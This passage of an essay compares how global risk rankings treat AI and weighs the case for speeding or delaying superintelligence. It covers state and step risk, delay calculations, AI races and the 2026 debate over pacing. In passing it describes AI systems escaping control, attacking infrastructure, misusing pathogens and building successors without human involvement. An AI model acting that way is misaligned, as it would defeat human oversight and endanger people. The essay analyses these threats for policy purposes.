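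The World Economic Forum's heading is the broadest. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" covers any harm, intended or not, to people, businesses, ecosystems or economies, so a respondent thinking of lost jobs and one thinking of human extinction would have scored the same item. But the Forum separately lists disinformation and cyber insecurity, which AI contributes to, and these ranked second and sixth over two years. If the Forum had counted forged videos and automated hacking under AI, the item would probably have ranked well above 30th.

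### Two years, ten years and a century

The Forum's survey gives the clearest evidence of how much the time period matters, because the same people scored the same 33 risks under the same definitions for both periods. AI rose from 30th over two years to 5th over ten, the largest climb of any risk. The top risk also changed, from conflict between states over trade and investment to extreme weather.

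The respondents apparently believed that AI was less severe than most risks for now but would not remain so. An official could easily misuse the rankings by quoting only the 30th place to claim that experts consider AI a minor problem, or only the 5th to claim that they consider it among the worst.

Britain's register uses short periods because local emergency services and ministries need to know which near-term events to train and buy equipment for. Officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk and estimate its likelihood over two years for attacks and five years for other risks. They treat AI as a chronic risk, one that develops slowly and weakens the country over time, and in July 2025 they put it in a separate *Chronic Risks Analysis*. The main register still covers cyberattacks, which AI may make easier.

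This division suits AGI less well than it suits lost jobs and disinformation, which build up gradually. If a system escaped control and attacked a power grid, firefighters and hospitals would face an acute emergency, however the government had classified the risk beforehand. Leaving such a scenario out of the main register is reasonable if officials think it very unlikely within five years. Someone who expects AGI by 2030 would dispute that forecast and want the scenario added.

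The Center for AI Safety's statement specifies no time period, so someone who thought AI might cause extinction in 2030 could sign it alongside someone who thought it might happen in 2130. This helped bring many people together, but nobody can compare the statement with a risk register that covers two years.

### How bad is bad enough?

The British register puts an emergency in its highest band for loss of life if it causes more than 1,000 deaths. The Global Challenges Foundation's threshold is 10% of humanity, which is about 800,000 times higher. Floods and power cuts can therefore rank high in the register and be absent from the foundation's report without either body being mistaken.

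Thresholds can also favour slow or sudden harms. Obesity will never kill a tenth of humanity in a single event, so it could not appear in a list of global catastrophes. But it easily passes a threshold of a billion DALYs, because losses are added up over 75 years. *Future Health Scenario Platform*, a workshop description for the same World Health Summit, notes that by the Commission's measure there are many more major catastrophic threats than some people have assumed. That is largely a result of the measure. The Commission's list would have had two entries if it had included only dangers that could cause extinction.

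RAND itself has used two thresholds. In 2024 it looked at risks that could seriously set back civilisation, and included nuclear war. In the 2025 study that the Breakthrough Journal essay criticised, it asked about extinction and ruled out nuclear weapons as a direct cause. The results differ because extinction is a higher threshold, not because RAND had become less worried about nuclear war.

### Who was in the room

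The Commission grew out of an institute that measures the burden of disease, and it required data for each threat. High blood pressure and smoking have decades of data, so their place on the list is unsurprising. The *Bulletin* began with scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb, and it still ranks nuclear weapons first in its statements. Both bodies know their own subjects well, but their claims about subjects their members don't study deserve more caution.

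People inside AI companies give much higher numbers than the Commission did. Anderson compares the Commission's figures with a post by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic. In September 2026 Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10%, over three times the chance the tournament's AI specialists gave for the rest of the century. Elon Musk has spoken of a 20% chance of "annihilation". In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", but that could include outcomes far short of extinction.

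Employees of these companies see new systems before anyone else, which is a reason to listen to them. But they have also chosen careers that make most sense if AI will be extremely powerful, and reporters quote the most alarming of them more often than the rest. The tournament recruited its forecasters more systematically, but they answered before ChatGPT existed. The Commission's figures for AI were therefore four years old when it published them.

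Signatures are weaker evidence than either. Only people who agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement signed it, so the list of names shows that many prominent researchers take the danger seriously, but not what share of researchers do.

The order of risks also varies with where people live, for good reasons. In the Commission's results, obesity and poor mental health matter most in rich regions, while low education causes much of the loss in poor ones. Infosalus reports that sub-Saharan Africa would suffer about 70% of the avoidable harm from a collapse of health aid. A health minister there and one in Britain could accept every number in the report and still put different threats first.

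### Disagreements that better definitions would not remove

If all seven bodies asked about extinction from any kind of AI by 2100, most of the differences in the first table would disappear, but the dispute over probability would remain. The superforecasters and the AI specialists answered that same question, and their answers differed almost eightfold. The Commission acknowledges "wide divergence" among forecasters on AI in its own report. They disagree about when AGI will arrive and whether people will be able to control it, and listing AI under a different heading would not settle either question.

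A second factual dispute is over the risk of human extinction from nuclear war. The Commission says a nuclear war could cause extinction because soot could block sunlight and cause famine in every region of the world. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks extinction is unlikely, and climate modellers disagree about how much soot there would be. To support its concern, the Commission counted 22 accidents with nuclear weapons and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010. These records make a war more plausible, but they can't show whether anyone would survive the famine.

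People also disagree about how much governments could reduce the danger from AI. The Commission's 10.4 billion is the gap between a good future and a bad one, so a figure that large is right only if policy can greatly reduce the danger. Safeguards against criminals might do that, but nobody has a proven method for preventing loss of control. If none exists, the best plausible future is nearly as dangerous as the worst. Someone pessimistic about alignment would therefore give AI a lower score on this measure, even though they think the danger is greater.

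New evidence could change the order soon. The Commission wants a permanent monitor to update its figures as threats develop. Obesity's figure of 23.1 billion is based on measurements from every country and is unlikely to change much from year to year. The AI figure is theoretical, as CNN points out, because no malicious use of AI has yet done harm on a global scale. It would overtake obesity if it rose by a factor of about 2.2, which is much smaller than the gap between the two groups of forecasters in 2022.

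## Does the order in which technologies arrive change the priority?

The order in which technologies arrive can change the priority because one technology may protect people from another. Risk lists leave this out when they score each danger separately. A respirator is worth more if factories make it before a pandemic than after it, and a superintelligence that did what people wanted might protect them from weapons that nobody has built yet. Someone can therefore make AI the top priority because they fear engineered pathogens, or want AI soon even though they fear it most.

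### Risks that build up and risks that people run once

A state risk builds up with each year people spend in a dangerous condition. A family living below a volcano faces a state risk, because every year brings another chance of an eruption. A step risk comes once, at a transition such as a rocket launch. Delaying the launch by a year doesn't add to the crew's step risk, and it gives engineers time to check the fuel lines.

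Nuclear war and asteroid strikes are state risks. Writers on the subject usually treat the creation of the first superintelligence as a step risk. A system that is hostile or indifferent to people would soon cause disaster, while one aligned with their aims might help them prevent wars, stop outbreaks and deflect asteroids.

Bostrom used this distinction in *Superintelligence* to argue about the order in which technologies arrive. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) explains the reasoning. If an aligned superintelligence comes first, people face only the risk from AI, because the system can guide them through the invention of everything else. If it comes last, they have to survive synthetic biology, then perhaps nanotechnology, and then AI.

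### What 8% and 10% imply

McAleese used Ord's estimates for this century to calculate the total risk under each order. He took Ord's 10% for AI and combined the estimates for engineered pandemics and two catch-all categories of human-made danger into a risk of about 8%. If AI comes first, the total risk is 10%, assuming that AI that goes well would remove the other risks. If the others come first, humanity has a 92% chance of surviving them and then a 90% chance of surviving AI, so the total risk is 17.2%.

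That calculation depends on AI being equally dangerous whenever it arrives. McAleese doubts this because an earlier arrival would leave less time for alignment research. He guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of research would lower that figure by about one percentage point. At that rate, building AI eight years earlier would add about eight percentage points to its risk, more than the 7.2 points gained from the better order.

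The 8% is also less reliable than it looks. More than half of it comes from the catch-all categories, and nobody knows whether an unforeseen danger will arrive before or after AI. McAleese treats the whole 8% as step risk, but engineered viruses are at least partly a state risk, because people could use the tools for making them in any year after those tools exist.

He suggests that hastening AI might reduce total risk if the other technologies were more dangerous than AI. But comparing the two totals can mislead, because a one-year delay exposes people to only one year's share of the 8%. If the 8% is spread evenly over a century, that share is less than 0.1 percentage points, whereas McAleese thinks a year of research reduces AI risk by a full percentage point. On those figures, delay would reduce total risk even if the other technologies were several times as dangerous as AI.

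McAleese puts the combined risk from nuclear war, climate change and natural hazards at 0.003% a year, so low that the world could wait 1,000 years for superintelligence if these were the only other dangers. He thinks new technologies rule out a wait that long, but probably don't rule out waiting another year.

### The price of a ten-year delay

Suppose a superintelligence built today would carry a 10% risk, other dangers run at 0.1% a year, and an aligned superintelligence would end them. Building it now gives humanity a 90% chance of survival. After a ten-year wait, the chance of survival is the chance of getting through those years multiplied by the chance that AI then goes well. If *a* is the risk from AI after the wait, the two choices are equally good when

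0.999¹⁰ × (1 − *a*) = 0.90

This gives *a* ≈ 9.1%, so the delay is worthwhile only if ten years of work cut AI risk from 10% to about 9.1% or lower. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of yearly risk.

| Other risks per year | Chance of another catastrophe in ten years | AI risk must fall from 10% to | Points removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003% | 0.03% | 9.97% | 0.03 |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.1 |
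| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.1% | 0.9 |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 5.4% | 4.6 |
| 1% | 9.6% | 0.5% | 9.5 |

Above about 1.05% a year, the wait would be a mistake even if it made AI perfectly safe.

At McAleese's pace of research, scaled to the starting risk here, AI risk would fall by a fiftieth of its starting level each year, or two percentage points in ten years. Waiting would then be right as long as other risks stayed below about 0.22% a year. The answer therefore depends mostly on how much AI risk falls each year compared with the yearly risk from everything else, and less on the starting level of AI risk. If AI risk started at 50% and other risks were 0.1% a year, the delay would need to reduce AI risk by only half a percentage point to be worthwhile.

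The tournament's superforecasters thought AI much less dangerous than Ord did, but their estimates also support delaying it. Their estimates of extinction risk from nuclear war and engineered pathogens together come to about 0.001% a year, or 0.01% over ten years. A ten-year delay would offset that risk if it lowered their estimate for AI from 0.38% to 0.37%.

The calculation also assumes that superintelligence would end the other risks. If superintelligence left those risks unchanged, people would face them whether AI came early or late, so any improvement in AI safety would justify waiting.

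### When waiting stops paying

Safety research may have diminishing returns, as people solve the easier problems first. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) cites a rule for this case from a 2021 model by Binder. Under this rule, people should keep waiting to build superintelligence until the proportional yearly improvement in the chance that AI goes well falls to the yearly risk from other sources.

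Suppose research removes a twentieth of the remaining AI risk each year, starting from 10%. If other risks are 0.1% a year, the safest choice is to wait about 33 years, until AI risk is down to 2%. If they are 0.01% a year, the safest wait is about 78 years, and if they are 0.5%, it is only two. The forum essay *a simple model of agi deployment risk* similarly concludes that accepting an AI risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. It adds that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to take bigger risks.

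Bostrom's paper shows why. He considers only the interests of people now alive, about 170,000 of whom die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who may die in surgery but will certainly die without it. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and a successful superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would extend life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, building it raises average life expectancy when

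(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If the medicine gave people only 20 more years, the limit would fall to about 33%.

If people have an average of 40 years left to live, their yearly risk of death is about 2.5%, which is 25 times the 0.1% in the earlier example. This is why Bostrom usually finds that the best delay is a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly. He often prefers moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment, when there is a finished system to test.

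The result depends on counting ordinary deaths as a harm of delay and giving no weight to people who would never be born if humanity died out. Someone who shares Parfit's view of extinction would reject the second choice. Bostrom acknowledges in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he postponed an analysis aimed at minimising existential risk. In *full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls the paper accelerationist and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. "Accelerationist" is a fair description of the paper's general direction, although Bostrom leaves room for a pause.

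### AI as a source of further weapons

All these calculations treat the other risks as independent of AI, but MacAskill and Moorhouse give a reason to doubt that in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They expect AI that can replace human researchers to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. The world's research effort now grows by less than 5% a year, while the total intellectual work that AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as the total that humans can do. Once the AI total is close to the human total, research would speed up enormously.

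The results could include new biological weapons, swarms of drones, nanotechnology and weapons nobody has yet imagined. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the pace by imagining the century after 1925 compressed into ten years. About 200 days would separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first atomic test. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

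This strengthens the case for putting AI first, since whoever controls the speed of AI partly controls when the other dangers arrive. It also means that delaying AI adds less risk from those dangers. If half of the 0.1% yearly risk came from weapons that people could invent only with advanced AI, a delay would postpone that half too. AI risk would then have to fall only to about 9.55%, rather than 9.1%, to justify the delay.

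But the argument undermines the plan to speed up AI so that it arrives before other dangerous technologies. A system able to do research would come before an aligned superintelligence, and people could use it to design weapons in the meantime. Some of the dangers that the plan was meant to avoid would then arrive sooner.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast can be disputed. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note the objection that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect progress to be fastest in fields such as mathematics and computational biology, and slower where experiments take a long time, as in drug development. If so, AI could help design pathogens before it helps doctors test treatments, although building a weapon also takes laboratory work.

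### Defences before, during and after

MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that some problems will arrive before an aligned superintelligence does, and that slow institutions have to start preparing early. They therefore reject the view that everything depends on alignment and that an aligned superintelligence would solve all the remaining problems.

People need defences against pathogens and nuclear weapons before superintelligence arrives, because the weapons, or the knowledge to make them, already exist. A country also couldn't stockpile respirators or refit hospitals within a week of a machine designing a new virus.

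The danger of nuclear war could rise during the transition to advanced AI. Rendall and colleagues write that competition over AI might lead governments to automate parts of the launch decision, and leave each side unsure how strong the other is. A state that saw its rival about to gain a decisive lead might attack first, though they think policymakers could instead dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Taiwan is an obvious flashpoint because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. A system for detecting false alarms would therefore be most useful when AI was advancing fastest.

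The need to reduce other risks might continue even after alignment succeeded. An aligned system does what its operators want, and Rendall and colleagues expect leaders to demand AI that serves their own interests rather than humanity's. Two rival states with obedient superintelligences could still threaten each other with nuclear weapons. Aligned AI would end the other risks only if the people who control it used it for that purpose and persuaded or forced everyone else to go along.

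McAleese thinks a war between great powers would make it harder for governments and companies to agree on limits on AI. A grant for nuclear diplomacy that helps prevent such a war might therefore also reduce the risk from AI.

### Racing to a system that may not be aligned

Some people want their own country to reach superintelligence first because they expect it to use the system responsibly. In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the United States should build a healthy lead over China. He said the country could then use part of that lead for alignment work at the most dangerous moment, and negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

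Rendall and colleagues answer that this plan depends on China not attacking while it falls behind, and on the United States caring enough about safety to give up part of its lead. American control of superintelligence could also help a dictator at home. The race also makes alignment less likely to succeed, because it leaves less time for research, encourages secrecy and makes it harder for rivals to work together on safety.

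The benefits of developing superintelligence before other dangerous technologies always depend on alignment. A misaligned superintelligence would not protect people from pathogens and might use them against people. Even someone who wants AI early to end other dangers therefore has good reason to make alignment research a high priority. McAleese calls this research "robustly positive", meaning it is likely to help whether AI should come sooner or later, but he doesn't say the same of hastening AI.

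*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) examines whether governments would hold back, using a model of two self-interested states that can either race or pause. Each will agree to a mutual pause if it thinks losing control of AI would be bad enough. Otherwise, each fears the other's head start more than the danger, and both may race even when they expect the race to end in ruin. If the model is right, evidence about how bad loss of control would be could do more to bring about a moratorium than appeals to goodwill.

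### Slow the dangerous, speed the protective

Bostrom proposes differential technological development as an alternative to simply hurrying or delaying AI. Governments and researchers would slow the technologies that raise existential risk and speed up those that reduce it. This could change the order in which technologies arrive without hastening superintelligence.

For example, biologists could refrain from building mirror bacteria, as the 2024 group urged, while engineers developed detectors that work for any pathogen. AI companies could move computing power from building stronger models to safety research. If the biosecurity measures halved the other risks in the ten-year example, from 0.1% to 0.05% a year, AI risk would need to fall by only 0.45 percentage points for the delay to be worthwhile, half as much as before.

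Many technologies, such as mirror-image ribosomes, are hard to classify as dangerous or protective. An AI model that finds flaws in software, for example, can help both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them. Rendall and colleagues report that several writers want AI developers to favour designs that give defenders an advantage, but it is uncertain whether anyone can shift the balance towards defenders once superintelligence exists.

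Slowing a technology everywhere also takes coordination and may become harder with time. McAleese worries that if computer chips kept improving during a pause, many small groups could later afford to build a superintelligence, including some with no safety staff. He would prefer to slow hardware progress too. If superintelligence ever became cheap enough for anyone to build, it would become a state risk, with a new chance of disaster each year, rather than a single step.

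### The argument over pace in 2026

Whether to hurry or delay AI development became a public dispute in 2026. In July, six writers, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a plan for slowing the AI race. Larsen told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that development should take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so", instead of one year.

In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for companies to slow the improvement of their models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two before the critical level could greatly reduce the danger. But delay could also postpone medical advances, since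 he expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he fears that authoritarian states would lead if democracies didn't build it. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants to keep advanced chips from China so that a slowdown doesn't let it overtake the United States.

President Trump rejected the idea, insisting that whoever wins AI wins. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the idea an attempt to hold back China's AI.

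Amodei gave more detail in November, when he proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days to stop a model from producing its own successor without human involvement, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment and postponed training its next leading model by at least six weeks. Häggström's (2026) *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* compares this to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop.

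Lifland (2026) replied for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so it will probably require an international agreement. He wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate. If China were determined to race regardless, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to it.

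| Who | Delay they favour | What they think delay costs | What they think delay buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | None | A Chinese victory | Little, since a smart president can control AI |
| Bostrom | Usually a few years at most | The deaths of people now alive | A safer launch, but with gains that may soon be too small |
| Amodei | An extra year or two | Later cures, and an authoritarian lead if democracies slow too much | A large fall in risk |
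| Lifland | Many years | A Chinese lead, unless China agrees to slow down too | Enough time to solve alignment, which a year or two would not provide |

Much of the difference between Amodei and Lifland depends on how quickly safety research works. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of pacing in which this is the central unknown. Gan applies state and step risk within AI development: running a powerful model carries some danger each month (state risk), and building a stronger one carries more (step risk). Slowing down therefore adds months of exposure, and a pause produces no safety knowledge if the company uses all its computers to serve customers.

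Gan uses an illustrative scenario from the AI Futures Project in which AI advances at full speed from automated programming to outperforming top experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance of loss of control. He limits the danger to about 1% a month and allows a year of delay, roughly the time a rival would need to catch up. Researchers must halve the danger almost six times to stay within the limit. Each halving takes 2.9 months with every computer devoted to safety, so the work takes at least 17.2 of the 30 months available.

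If research were less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy could meet both the limit and the deadline. With research somewhat above that minimum, one policy that meets both leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe and deprives customers of 13% of the value of five years of AI services. These percentages are based on the AI Futures Project's judgements, not measurements, so they show how much depends on the pace of research but not what that pace is.

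Gan's model leaves out pathogens and nuclear weapons, and the harms of delay that Amodei, Lifland and Trump stress are mostly lost cures and a Chinese lead. This omission hardly matters for a short delay. With other risks at 0.1% a year, a two-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts AI risk from 10% to 9.8%. But the other risks add up over a decade or more, so the people who want the longest slowdown have the most reason to also fund vaccines, detectors and nuclear diplomacy.
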